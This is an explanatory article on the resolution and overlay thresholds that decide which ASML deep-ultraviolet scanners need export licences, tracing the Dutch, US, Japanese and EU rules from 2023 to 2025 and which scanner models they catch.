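# The technical limits that decide which ASML DUV scanners need an export licence for China

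## What do resolution and overlay measure in a chip-printing machine?

A scanner uses light to print the pattern of a computer chip onto a silicon disc called a wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, builds scanners that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at wavelengths of 193 or 248 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and others that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm. Whether a DUV scanner needs an export licence for China depends largely on two measured properties, resolution and overlay. Resolution describes how fine a pattern the machine can print, and the Dutch and American rules set the threshold at 45 nm. Overlay is the error in placing a new pattern on top of an existing one, and its thresholds are 1.50 nm (about six or seven silicon atoms side by side) and 2.40 nm.

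### Printing a chip layer by layer

The pattern for one layer sits on a mask, or reticle, a plate that the light shines through. A lens shrinks the image and focuses it onto the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating called resist. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. According to ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, that machine's lens shrinks the pattern by a factor of four, and each copy fills a field of up to 26 by 33 mm. During each exposure, the mask and wafer both move so that the light sweeps across them, as in a photocopier, which is why the machine is called a scanner.

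Between exposures, the wafer leaves the machine. The chip factory, or fab, develops the resist, etches the pattern into the material underneath, deposits new material, coats the wafer with resist again and sends it back for the next mask. Each pass defines one flat set of shapes. A chip needs many such sets to form the transistors at the bottom, several levels of wiring above them, and the small vertical connections, called vias, between levels. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, reports that a typical device has 50 or more mask levels, only some of them critical. Raaijmakers (2021), reporting a talk by ASML's Bart Paarhuis, gives the number as 60. In the most advanced fabs, EUV scanners print the first layers, DUV scanners with water under the lens print the next ones, and DUV scanners with air under the lens print the remaining, less critical layers.

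All these layers have to line up. Paarhuis explained that if a via lands partly beside the wire it should touch, the contact area shrinks and the resistance rises, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy. Larger errors can stop the chip from working. The journal paper *Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* (2019) describes vias that overlap so little of a wire that the circuit stays open, and neighbouring wires so close together that the insulation between them breaks down.

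Etching, deposition and clamping also stretch and bend the wafer a little, so a scanner has to measure it afresh before every exposure. Raaijmakers follows the sequence on ASML's NXT:2050i, which has two moving stages for wafers:

- At the measuring position, a level sensor maps the height of the wafer's surface, which can vary by as much as a thousand nanometres. The machine uses the map to keep the surface in focus.
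- An alignment sensor finds special marks on the wafer and compares their positions with two marks on a reference plate beside it. The comparison gives the wafer's position and its deformation.
- The stages swap places, and the measured wafer moves under the lens.
- Seven sensors in the same reference plate pick up marks projected from the mask. The machine now knows where both the mask and the wafer lie relative to the plate, and it starts exposing.

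The NXT:2050i gets through 295 wafers an hour this way.

### The resolution formula

Engineers usually state resolution for a pattern of dense parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. Half of it, the half-pitch, equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

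half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture (NA) measures the range of angles over which the lens collects light, and the coefficient k1 accounts for the rest of the printing process. A chipmaker can print finer lines with a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a lower k1, although ASML says k1 cannot physically go below 0.25.

The limit comes from diffraction. A mask with regular lines splits the incoming light into one beam that goes straight through and others that leave at an angle on either side. In air, the sine of the angle between the straight beam and the first diffracted beam is the wavelength divided by the pitch, so a finer pitch gives a wider angle. To form an image of the lines, the lens must catch at least two beams, because interference between them makes the bright and dark stripes. A single beam would light the resist evenly.

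When light falls straight down on the mask, the undiffracted beam passes through the middle of the lens, and the diffracted beam must fit between the middle and the edge. This means wavelength / pitch can be no greater than NA, so the smallest half-pitch is 0.5 × wavelength / NA. If the light is tilted so that the undiffracted beam enters at one edge of the lens, the diffracted beam can enter at the opposite edge. Wavelength / pitch can then be as large as twice the NA, which reduces the smallest half-pitch to 0.25 × wavelength / NA. Tilting the light further doesn't help, because one of the two beams would miss the lens.

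Real machines fall slightly short of this limit. Mack (2004), in *Got a Litho Question?*, a magazine column from the equipment maker KLA-Tencor, put the practical limit for k1 at about 0.28 for dipole illumination, which lights the mask from two small spots on opposite sides. A dipole prints lines in only one direction. Four spots on the diagonals can print vertical and horizontal lines together, but raise the theoretical limit by a factor of the square root of two, to about 0.35. ASML quotes a resolution of 38 nm for the NXT:1980Di with a dipole, which works out to a k1 of 0.27, and 40 nm with a four-spot arrangement it calls C-quad.

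The export rules ignore these practical differences and fix the coefficient, which they call the K factor, at 0.25. They use this value, the wavelength and the maximum NA to calculate a "minimum resolvable feature size". The resulting figure is slightly finer than what the scanner will print in one exposure. For the NXT:1980Di it is about 36 nm, while ASML specifies 38 nm.

The formula's single-exposure limit applies to the pitch, as Poonawala, Borodovsky and Milanfar (2007) point out in *ILT for Double Exposure Lithography with Conventional and Novel Materials*. An individual line can be much narrower than half the smallest pitch if the neighbouring lines are far enough away, so the usual description of the formula as "smallest feature size" overstates what it limits. A fab can therefore print widely spaced thin lines and fill the gaps in a second round, which is the basis of multiple patterning.

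### Why water helps

Air limits the NA. The NA is the sine of the widest angle of light multiplied by the refractive index of the material the light crosses, and this product stays the same as the light passes from one material to the next. *Immersion Lithography*, an excerpt from a field guide published by the optics society SPIE, explains that the material with the lowest index from the lens to the resist therefore limits the NA of the whole path. Air has an index of 1.0 and a sine cannot exceed 1, so a lens above air cannot have an NA above 1.0. Light at angles that would give a higher NA never leaves the glass, because the surface between lens and air reflects all of it.

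Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at a wavelength of 193 nm. An immersion scanner keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the theoretical limit on NA to about 1.44. The resist does not lower this limit because its index is higher, at about 1.7. Reaching a higher NA requires a new lens that sends out light at angles air would have blocked, because adding water under an existing lens leaves its NA unchanged. Mack predicted a practical maximum of 1.3 to 1.35, and the technology settled in that range. ASML lists an NA of 1.35 for the *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and calls it the highest in the industry.

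The formula gives these half-pitches for 193 nm light at a k1 of 0.25:

| Between lens and wafer | NA | Smallest half-pitch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air, a high-end dry lens | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Air, theoretical limit | 1.00 | 48 nm |
| Water, ASML's immersion scanners | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Water, theoretical limit | 1.44 | 34 nm |

No dry scanner at this wavelength can reach 45 nm by the legal formula, because it would need an NA of at least 1.07, and NA can't exceed 1 in air.

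Water also makes focusing easier. SPIE's *193nm immersion lithography*, an early review of the technology, compares a dry and an immersion machine with the same NA printing the same 90 nm lines. The immersion machine tolerated about twice the focus error. But components of the resist leached into the water, bubbles distorted the image, and droplets left on the wafer spoiled the resist. A process that engineers had not yet tuned for immersion typically added 4 to 20% more defects than dry printing. The review also predicted that new fluids and lens materials would raise the NA to 1.55 and eventually 1.65, but ASML's immersion machines reach only 1.35.

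ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make immersion scanners. Nikon's *Options and Upgrades* covers a series of models that runs up to the S636E.

### Node names are labels

Chip generations, or nodes, have names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" that are easy to confuse with a scanner's resolution, which is also given in nanometres. The node names are industry labels and don't give the size of any particular feature. Semiconductor Engineering describes the "3nm generation" as having a metal pitch of 22 nm, which means that the finest wires repeat every 22 nm. Their half-pitch is therefore 11 nm, nearly four times the number in the name.

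By 2006, node names no longer matched physical dimensions. Lin (2006), an early advocate of immersion lithography, pairs the 45 nm logic node with a half-pitch of 65 nm. The legal limit of 45 nm is a calculated half-pitch and has no connection with the 45 nm node, although the shared number makes them easy to confuse.

The American rules use both resolution and node. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), issued by the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies the resolution formula to scanners, so a measurement can settle whether a scanner falls under 45 nm. Its definition of an advanced logic chip includes any with a "technology node" of 16/14 nm or less. It defines that term by reference to the "Node Range" figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, so determining a chip's node means consulting a naming convention.

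### Overlay

Overlay error has a size and a direction at every point on the wafer. At one spot the new pattern may sit 0.6 nm too far left, and a few millimetres away it may sit 0.4 nm too high. *Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* defines overlay error as the difference between the placement errors of the two patterns. A distortion that is identical in both layers therefore causes no overlay error, even though both patterns are in the wrong place. If the machine prints one layer perfectly and distorts the other, the overlay error equals the whole distortion.

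It matters whether the same machine prints both layers, because every lens has its own small aberrations and every chuck (the table that holds the wafer) has its own shape. Much of the resulting error cancels out when a wafer returns to the same equipment. Dedicated chuck overlay (DCO), or single-machine overlay, measures the error that remains when the wafer goes back to the same chuck for the second layer. The legal definitions from BIS and Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch government gazette, are looser and require only that the same lithographic system prints both patterns.

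Matched-machine overlay applies when one scanner prints the first pattern and a different scanner prints the second. Semiconductor Digest's *Expanding capabilities in existing fabs with lithography tool-matching* describes how engineers test it. They print a test pattern on a wafer with the older machine, then print the same pattern over it with the newer one. The difference between the two patterns' positions combines errors from the stages, the lenses and the masks. The engineers subtract the separately measured mask errors and adjust the machines to match as closely as possible, though some difference always remains. For the NXT:1980Di, ASML specifies 1.6 nm or less on a single machine and 2.5 nm or less between machines. Nikon's *Enabling ArF Extension with Overlay Enhancement Solutions* reports under 2.0 nm for its S621D alone, and under 4.5 nm when an S620D had printed the first layer.

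A fab that wants single-machine overlay in production must send each wafer back to the scanner that printed the earlier layer, and wait if that scanner is busy. Even then the finished chip will not match the DCO figure, because etching and deposition damage the alignment marks on real wafers. Jan Mulkens, an ASML fellow, told Semiconductor Engineering that leading customers were getting overlay of 2 to 2.5 nm on actual products. Overlay improved about a thousandfold in 43 years, according to *Holistic lithography and metrology's importance in driving patterning fidelity* (van den Brink, 2016), and as scanners got better, wafer deformation and poor marks made up more of the remaining error.

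A scanner's DCO figure depends on its software and settings. A thin transparent foil, the pellicle, protects the mask from dust. As the mask accelerates back and forth, air pressure bends the foil, which shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm, a large part of the overlay budget. Raaijmakers reports that ASML addressed this with a software model that predicts the bending from the mask's movement and corrects for it during the exposure, to within 0.1 or 0.2 nm. Paarhuis said that ASML could easily raise the number of wafers per hour by giving the machine less time to measure or to stabilise the temperature, but this would worsen overlay.

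### How ASML tests DCO, and what the number means

The DCO test, as Raaijmakers describes it, uses a special mask with a grid of seven by seven measurement patterns.

1. The scanner prints the grid in the first layer, leaving 49 marks in each exposure field.
2. It prints the grid again in the next layer.
3. The scanner's alignment sensor reads the positions of the marks in both layers.
4. Software compares the two positions at each location and plots the difference as an arrow, whose length and direction show the overlay error there.

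A wafer 300 mm across has the area of roughly 80 full fields, so a test covering all of it would produce nearly 4,000 arrows. ASML typically repeats the test on twelve wafers in three lots. For the NXT:2050i, Paarhuis showed maximum errors of 0.8 and 0.7 nm on "champion" wafers, the best ASML had obtained, against a specification of 1 nm.

Manufacturers and researchers use different statistics to reduce thousands of arrows to one number. Nikon quotes the mean plus three sigma, which is the average error plus three standard deviations. *Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* uses the same measure but takes the absolute value of the mean. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary*, an old ASML record for a used dry scanner, specifies single-machine and matched-machine overlay as "overlay max 99.7%", which presumably means the largest error after leaving out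 the worst 0.3% of points. ASML's product page for the NXT:1980Di describes its figures as "full-wafer-coverage" overlay and doesn't name a statistic.

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 99.7% of them lie within three sigma and the two conventions give the same answer, but a literal maximum gives a different one. Among 4,000 independent readings, about 11 would fall outside three sigma, and the largest would probably be some 20% beyond it. A scanner with a three-sigma overlay of 1.4 nm might therefore have a maximum error of 1.7 nm, which is above the 1.50 nm threshold.

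Both the Dutch and the American rules refer to a "maximum" DCO value without defining which statistic that is. BIS does specify "mean + 3 sigma" for the overlay limits on mask-making and electron-beam equipment in the same entry of its control list. The obvious figure to use for DCO is the one in the manufacturer's specification, which would let the manufacturer choose the statistic.

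## What do the Dutch, American and Japanese rules say?

A "controlled" scanner is one that its maker can export only with a government licence. The Dutch and American licensing authorities can grant, restrict or refuse each application, and neither country's rules ban the sale of any DUV scanner outright. The basic Dutch text, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), prohibits the export of listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister for foreign trade. The exporter applies through customs and must name the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement about the end use. The minister may attach conditions to a licence. A licence does not guarantee delivery, because the minister may withdraw it if the exporter gave false information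 or broke the conditions, or if Dutch foreign and security policy gives reason to.

The American rules indicate how licence applications will be decided, while the Dutch regulation doesn't indicate how the minister will decide. Under the policy BIS published in October 2023, it applies a presumption of denial to applications for scanners going to a Chinese company's advanced fab. If the customer's work would not by itself require a licence, BIS decides case by case. It presumes approval, even for a fab in China, if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States or an allied country and is not majority-owned by a Chinese company. It also presumes approval when a foreign product outside American jurisdiction does the same job.

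### The Dutch list of 2023

The Dutch government published its regulation on 30 June 2023 and brought it into force on 1 September. The lithography entry, numbered 3B001.f.4, covers scanners and also steppers, which expose a whole field at once instead of sweeping light across it. One branch of the entry takes in any such machine with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV. The other branch is for DUV machines and has three conditions:

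- The light source has a wavelength of 193 nm or longer.
- The minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), calculated with a K factor of 0.25, is 45 nm or less.
- The maximum dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) is 1.50 nm or less.

The first band of controlled DUV scanners covers machines that meet all three criteria. Dry scanners fall outside it because their resolution is too coarse, however good their overlay is. An immersion scanner with a DCO of 1.6 nm, such as the NXT:1980Di, also falls outside, although its resolution is well within the limit. Both limits include the stated value, so a machine with a resolution of exactly 45 nm and a DCO of exactly 1.50 nm needs a licence.

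The regulation does not mention China. The notes to the text in Staatscourant define "export" as taking goods out of the EU's customs territory. ASML therefore also needs a licence to send a first-band scanner to Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, while moving one from the Netherlands to Germany is not an export. The ministry expected 24 applications initially and about 20 a year after that for all the equipment in the regulation, which also covers some deposition machines and EUV pellicles. These numbers are small for a worldwide requirement, which suggests that one licence can cover many shipments.

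### The American entry of October 2023

BIS published its own scanner entry, 3B001.f.1.b, on 25 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. The wavelength condition, the 45 nm limit and the formula match the Dutch text. The overlay condition is wider, covering scanners with a maximum DCO of 1.50 nm or less and also those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, which form the second band. An immersion scanner with a DCO of 1.6 nm was therefore on the American list while the Dutch government still allowed its export without a licence.

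The American requirement applies to exports to Macau and to the countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS describes these destinations as being of national security concern or under arms embargoes. An exporter needs a licence to send them a scanner in either band, whatever the buyer intends to print with it.

However, the entry only covers items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American export rules. Items made in the United States are always subject to them, but ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands and Nikon builds its in Japan. The entry's practical effect therefore depends on how far American jurisdiction extends to foreign-made machines.

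### Zero de minimis

A foreign product exported to China is normally subject to the EAR if controlled American parts, software and technology make up more than 25% of its value. Below that threshold, the American content is *de minimis*, or too small to matter, and the foreign exporter can ignore the American list. A Dutch scanner with 10% American content would normally be exempt.

In October 2023 BIS removed this allowance for the second band. Any amount of American controlled content became enough to bring a foreign scanner under the EAR if three things were true:

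1. The scanner had an MRF of 45 nm or less and a maximum DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm.
2. The buyer was going to use it to develop or produce advanced-node logic chips.
3. The country that first exported it did not have the item on its own export control list.

The second condition uses the American definition of an advanced-node chip. At the time, this meant a logic chip with non-planar transistors (ones that stand up from the silicon, for example as fins) or a technology node of 16/14 nm or less, a NAND memory chip with at least 128 layers, or a DRAM memory chip with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. The rule's operative sentence applies the zero threshold only to the logic part of this definition, although BIS writes in its introduction as if the threshold applied to all three kinds of chip. A second-band scanner for a Chinese memory factory therefore kept the normal de minimis allowance,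 even if the factory made the country's most advanced DRAM.

The third condition makes the American rule a backstop, because BIS says it does not need to add its own control if the exporting country already has an equivalent one. This is also why BIS chose the second band. The Dutch government had required export licences for first-band scanners since 1 September 2023, but had no control on machines with a DCO above 1.50 nm.

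American rules can also apply to a sale because of who the customer is or who is involved. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even a dry scanner outside both bands, if it knows the item will go to a facility in China that makes advanced-node chips of any kind. If the exporter does not know whether the facility makes them, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment on the American control list. A separate rule on "U.S. persons" requires Americans to get a licence before they ship a scanner in either band to China or service one there, even when the machine is not subject to the EAR. BIS wrote that it had adjusted this rule to avoid unduly hindering Americans who work for companies from closely allied countries.

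### Japan's control on immersion machines

Japan acted before the other two governments. BIS records in a footnote to the zero de minimis rule that Japan added "ArF-wet lithography equipment" to its control list for all regions on 23 July 2023. ArF stands for argon fluoride, the gas mixture in lasers that produce 193 nm light, and "wet" means immersion. The Dutch requirement also applies to every destination rather than to a list of countries of concern.

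The footnote describes the technology but gives no figure for resolution or overlay. The missing resolution figure makes little difference, since today's immersion scanners are well within 45 nm. The overlay limit matters more, because Nikon sells an immersion scanner with a specified overlay of under 2.0 nm. If Japan's limit were 1.50 nm, Nikon could export that machine without a Japanese licence.

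Indirect evidence suggests that the Japanese control went further than the Dutch one. BIS introduced the footnote to list countries whose controls on the second band were equivalent to its own. It listed Japan but not the Netherlands, which by then had been requiring licences for first-band scanners for almost two months. BIS evidently thought the Japanese item covered machines with a DCO above 1.50 nm. However, this is an American agency's reading of Japanese law, and it does not show whether the Japanese text has an overlay test.

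### September 2024: licensing moves to The Hague

The Dutch government closed the gap with Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published on 6 September 2024 and in force from the next day. The amendment added entry 3B801.f.6 for scanners with an MRF of 45 nm or less and a maximum DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The first band kept its limits and became entry 3B801.f.5. The ministry renumbered the entries because the EU had since assigned the old codes to other products. The DUV entries no longer include the branch for wavelengths below 193 nm.

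Suppose ASML wants to ship an immersion scanner with a DCO of 1.6 nm and less than 25% American content from the Netherlands to a fab in China. Up to 6 September 2024, the licence requirement depended on what the fab was going to make. If it was going to make 14 nm logic chips, the zero de minimis rule applied and ASML needed a licence from BIS. If it was going to make memory chips or older planar logic chips, the scanner did not need a licence under the Dutch or the American equipment list.

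From 7 September ASML needed a Dutch licence in all of these cases. Because the Netherlands now had the scanner on its own list, the American exception applied and the scanner regained its normal de minimis allowance. The Dutch government replaced the US government in deciding on scanners for 14 nm logic, and the Dutch rules have no published presumption of denial.

The amendment also widened the licence requirement. The American rule had covered foreign second-band scanners with little American content only if they were going to advanced logic production in a small group of countries. The Dutch entry covers every second-band scanner that leaves the EU, whatever the buyer plans to make. The ministry expected nine extra licence applications at first and five a year after that.

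Even with the American exception, a Dutch scanner with more than 25% American content is still subject to the EAR under the ordinary rule. The exception also lasts only as long as the Dutch listing, so if the Netherlands removed entry 3B801.f.6, the zero threshold would apply to Dutch second-band scanners again.

### The American rule of December 2024

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) separated the two bands in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply with the scanner changes by 31 December. The first band stayed in 3B001.f.1.b with the same limits. The second band moved to a new entry, 3B993.f.1, where the upper limit is written as 2.40 nm instead of 2.4 nm so that no one can argue that a machine at 2.43 nm rounds down into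 the band.

The move loosened the countrywide controls on the second band. BIS uses 3B993 for equipment that can help make advanced-node chips but also has legitimate uses in older production, and it concluded that such equipment does not warrant nationwide licence requirements or a presumption of denial. The zero de minimis rule from 2023 carried over to the new entry number.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its jurisdiction over the first band with a "foreign direct product rule". Such a rule covers a foreign item if American technology, software or tools were used to make it or one of its components, whatever its share of American content. BIS presumes that every chip depends on at least one American tool, because it found these tools to be so common in chip factories. A scanner contains many chips, so the rule potentially covers every first-band or EUV scanner going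 to China. BIS also set a zero de minimis level for these machines if they contain a chip of American origin.

It then exempted exporters in listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that belong to multilateral export control groups and have the power to control such equipment themselves. Exporters in other countries can qualify if their government has equivalent controls. Neither exemption covers a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. When ASML ships a first-band scanner from the Netherlands, the new American rule therefore does not require a licence in addition to the Dutch one.

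The second band has a different trigger. The American Entity List names organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence, and in December 2024 BIS marked some of them with a "Footnote 5" because they support, or could support, China's production of advanced-node chips. American jurisdiction now follows foreign-made equipment to these buyers. Exports from the Netherlands are generally exempt, but three other routes for a second-band scanner require an American licence:

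- A company with a Chinese parent ships the machine to a Footnote 5 buyer from any foreign country.
- A Dutch or Japanese company ships it from a country outside Country Group A:5, a group of close American partners.
- A Dutch or Japanese company transfers it to a Footnote 5 buyer from another user within China.

These provisions cover machines that have already left their country of origin and may no longer be subject to Dutch or Japanese export licensing. They do not apply when a machine moves from a warehouse to the fab it was originally intended for.

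BIS also replaced the half-pitch limit in its definition of an advanced-node DRAM chip, because manufacturers had found ways to fit in more memory without reducing the half-pitch, by making cells more compact or stacking them. Under the new definition, a DRAM chip is advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or its memory density is above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The scanner limits stayed the same, but the new definition affects which customers count as advanced.

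### The Dutch and EU lists in 2025

The Netherlands revised its list twice in 2025 without changing the scanner limits. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published on 15 January and in force from 1 April, keeps both bands and their wavelength, MRF and DCO conditions. It adds entries for upgrades, measuring equipment, more types of deposition and cleaning machine, and software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks.

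The second revision split the bands between EU and Dutch law. The European Commission added the first band to the EU's common list of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, with effect from 15 November 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) therefore removed entry 3B801.f.5 from the Dutch list. Its successor on the EU list is 3B501.f.1.b. According to the explanatory notes, the EU change did not alter the scope of the controls. Dutch customs replaced existing licences with new ones under the EU regulation, without requiring companies to reapply.

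A first-band scanner now needs a licence to leave the EU from any member state. The requirement for second-band scanners stayed on the Dutch national list, as 3B801.f.6, and the Dutch government can change it on its own.

### Parts, software and upgrades

Overlay depends partly on software and settings, so a Chinese fab could in principle buy a scanner just outside a controlled band and improve it later. Because the scanner would already be in China, regulators would need to watch exports of the parts, software or technical knowledge used to upgrade it.

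The Dutch regulation has covered upgrades to listed machines from the beginning. The heading of the list in Staatscourant includes "specially designed" parts and accessories, and separate entries cover software and technology for the development, production or use of a listed scanner. The September 2024 amendment extended these controls to the second band.

The American rules cover the two bands less evenly. The heading of 3B001, which contained both bands in 2023, includes specially designed components and accessories, but the heading of 3B993 does not. The American list covers software specially designed for the use of first-band machines, while the software entry that the Bureau of Industry and Security created for second-band machines covers development and production, along with some specific kinds of program. A replacement part or control program for a second-band scanner may therefore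 be on the Dutch list but not clearly covered by the new American entries.

The American and Dutch rules each have an entry for upgrades that raise a scanner's output. American entry 3B993.f.3 covers commodities that increase the number of wafers an hour by more than 1%, averaged over any time interval, and other entries cover software and technology that do the same. Dutch entry 3B801.f.7, published in the Staatscourant in January 2025, covers increases of "at least" 1%. On a scanner that prints 295 wafers an hour, 1% is about three wafers an hour. The American entry applies to upgrades for EUV scanners and both DUV bands, while the Dutch entry applies only to the two DUV bands. When the first band moved to the EU list, the Dutch government updated its entry so that it still covers upgrades for both bands.

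Neither government set a similar limit for overlay. No entry covers, for example, any part that improves a scanner's DCO by 0.1 nm. The closest entries are for separate measuring machines, whose results a fab can use to correct its scanners. American entry 3B993.q.2, in the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, covers two types:

- Stand-alone machines that measure the shape of a wafer before exposure, to improve the overlay or focus of an EUV scanner or of a DUV immersion scanner with an NA above 1.3.
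- Machines that measure overlay or focus on product wafers after the fab has developed the resist or etched the pattern. They must be accurate to 0.5 nm or better, and either fit into the equipment that coats and develops the resist or switch between wavelengths within 25 milliseconds.

The Dutch list has an almost identical entry for machines that measure after development or etching, but none for those that measure wafer shape beforehand. Both lists also cover computational lithography software for DUV masks, which models the printing process and adjusts the mask pattern to improve the result on the wafer. BIS warned that such software can reduce the smallest feature a DUV scanner can print to below 40 nm.

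Suppose a fab owns an immersion scanner with a DCO of 2.5 nm, outside both bands, and orders a part that would lower the DCO to 2.3 nm. The Dutch heading probably covers the part if the supplier also designed it for listed scanners. No lithography entry clearly covers a part designed only for the unlisted model, even though the upgraded scanner would have needed a licence if it had been exported with that DCO.

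American guidance partly addresses the problem through "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security added one for requests to service or upgrade a machine that a third party altered after export for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. It also ruled that a software key needs the same authorisation as the software or hardware it unlocks. But it kept its existing policies for keys that turn on dormant features, and these differ between product categories. A scanner maker that sold better overlay as a locked option would have to check which policy applied.

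### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the separate American rules on end use, listed companies and US persons, except where they determine whether a scanner in one of the bands needs a licence.

| Rule | Date | Resolution test | Overlay test (maximum DCO) | Destination or end-use condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, "ArF-wet" item | Added 23 July 2023 | 193 nm immersion; the American footnote gives no figure | The American footnote gives no figure | All regions |
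| Netherlands, 3B001.f.4 | In force 1 September 2023 | MRF of 45 nm or less | 1.50 nm or less | Any destination outside the EU |
| United States, 3B001.f.1.b, first band | In force 17 November 2023 | MRF of 45 nm or less | 1.50 nm or less | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China |
| United States, 3B001.f.1.b, second band | In force 17 November 2023 | MRF of 45 nm or less | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | Same countries. Zero de minimis for foreign scanners only if they are for advanced-node logic and the exporting country does not list the item |
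| Netherlands, 3B801.f.5 and f.6 | In force 7 September 2024 | MRF of 45 nm or less | f.5: 1.50 nm or less; f.6: above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Any destination outside the EU |
| United States, 3B001.f.1.b | In force 2 December 2024, compliance by 31 December | MRF of 45 nm or less | 1.50 nm or less | Macau and Country Group D:5; exemption for foreign-made scanners shipped from listed allies or countries with equivalent controls |
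| United States, 3B993.f.1 | In force 2 December 2024, compliance by 31 December | MRF of 45 nm or less | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | No nationwide requirement; rules for Footnote 5 buyers, and the zero de minimis rule from 2023 |
| Netherlands, 3B801.f.5 and f.6, with f.7 for upgrades | In force 1 April 2025 | MRF of 45 nm or less | Both bands unchanged | Any destination outside the EU; f.7 covers equipment that raises output by at least 1% |
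| EU, 3B501.f.1.b | In force 15 November 2025 | Scope unchanged, according to the Dutch notes | First band | Any destination outside the EU, from any member state |
| Netherlands, 3B801.f.6 | Kept on the national list from 15 November 2025 | MRF of 45 nm or less | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Any destination outside the EU |

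## Which scanners do the two tests catch?

ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists five immersion models and nine dry ones. Only the five immersion models meet the resolution test. The overlay test then places each of them in the first band, the second band or neither. For some models, the result depends on which published overlay figure one uses.

### The 45 nm test

ASML's immersion scanners use 193 nm light and a lens with an NA of 1.35. Their minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, well below the limit.

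ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* describes a dry machine whose NA the user can vary between 0.65 and 0.93. The rules use the maximum, so its MRF is 0.25 × 193 / 0.93 = 51.9 nm. The newer dry machine in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470* has the same maximum NA and so the same MRF. A 248 nm scanner with an NA of 0.93 has an MRF of 66.7 nm.

No dry scanner can reach the NA of 1.07 that the 45 nm limit requires at 193 nm, so dry scanners stay outside both bands whatever their overlay, even with a DCO of 1 nm. The XT:1460K, with a DCO of 3.5 nm or less, would fall outside the overlay limits anyway. Dry scanners are improving, and the NXT:1470 is the first one built on ASML's NXT platform, which the company's newer immersion scanners also use. It is also the first dry scanner to achieve an overlay better than 4.5 nm on customers' products.

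An immersion scanner could in theory escape the test if its maker restricted the lens's NA. "Lithos Graphien", the pseudonym of a chip-industry veteran who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that software can vary the NA, and suggests in *Litho World & Commerce* that a limit below 1.1 would satisfy the rule. But an NA of 1.1 gives an MRF of 43.9 nm, so the test would still catch the scanner. The limit would have to be just under 1.07. Graphien estimates that YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, would fall about 20% behind its competitors in memory capacity and would have to replace its masks for every layer. It is unclear from BIS's definitions whether "maximum numerical aperture" means the highest NA the lens can reach or the highest the software allows.

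### The old K factor let immersion scanners through

The 45 nm limit is older than the controls on immersion scanners. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) shows that, in January 2022, the EU entry covered scanners with a wavelength below 193 nm and any others with an MRF of 45 nm or less. The entry had no overlay condition and used a K factor of 0.35.

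| Scanner | MRF at K = 0.35 | MRF at K = 0.25 | Meets the current 45 nm test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion, 193 nm, NA 1.35 | 50.0 nm | 35.7 nm | Yes |
| Dry, 193 nm, NA 0.93 | 72.6 nm | 51.9 nm | No |
| Dry, 248 nm, NA 0.93 | 93.3 nm | 66.7 nm | No |

With the old factor, an immersion scanner that could print 38 nm lines had an MRF of 50 nm, so the entry did not cover it. A 193 nm scanner would have needed an NA of 1.50 to be covered, and water limits the NA to about 1.44. The entry covered EUV scanners because of their wavelength, but no immersion scanner that used water. It would have covered the scanners with an NA of 1.55 that engineers once expected to build with other fluids, since their MRF would have been 43.6 nm.

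The EU list adopts controls that countries agree on in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The American list apparently had the same text. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, an undated document from a technology distributor, reproduces the entry under American-style numbering, with the same wording and K factor. The EU's official text already used 0.35 nine months before the US Commerce Department's rules of October 2022, so the department did not invent the factor for those rules, although Graphien blames it for inserting the wrong one there.

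The Dutch and American governments lowered the K factor to 0.25 in 2023 and kept the 45 nm limit. This had the same effect as keeping the old factor and raising the limit to 63 nm. With the old factor, the formula gave 50 nm for immersion scanners and 73 nm for dry ones, so the change brought immersion scanners within the limit and left dry ones outside it.

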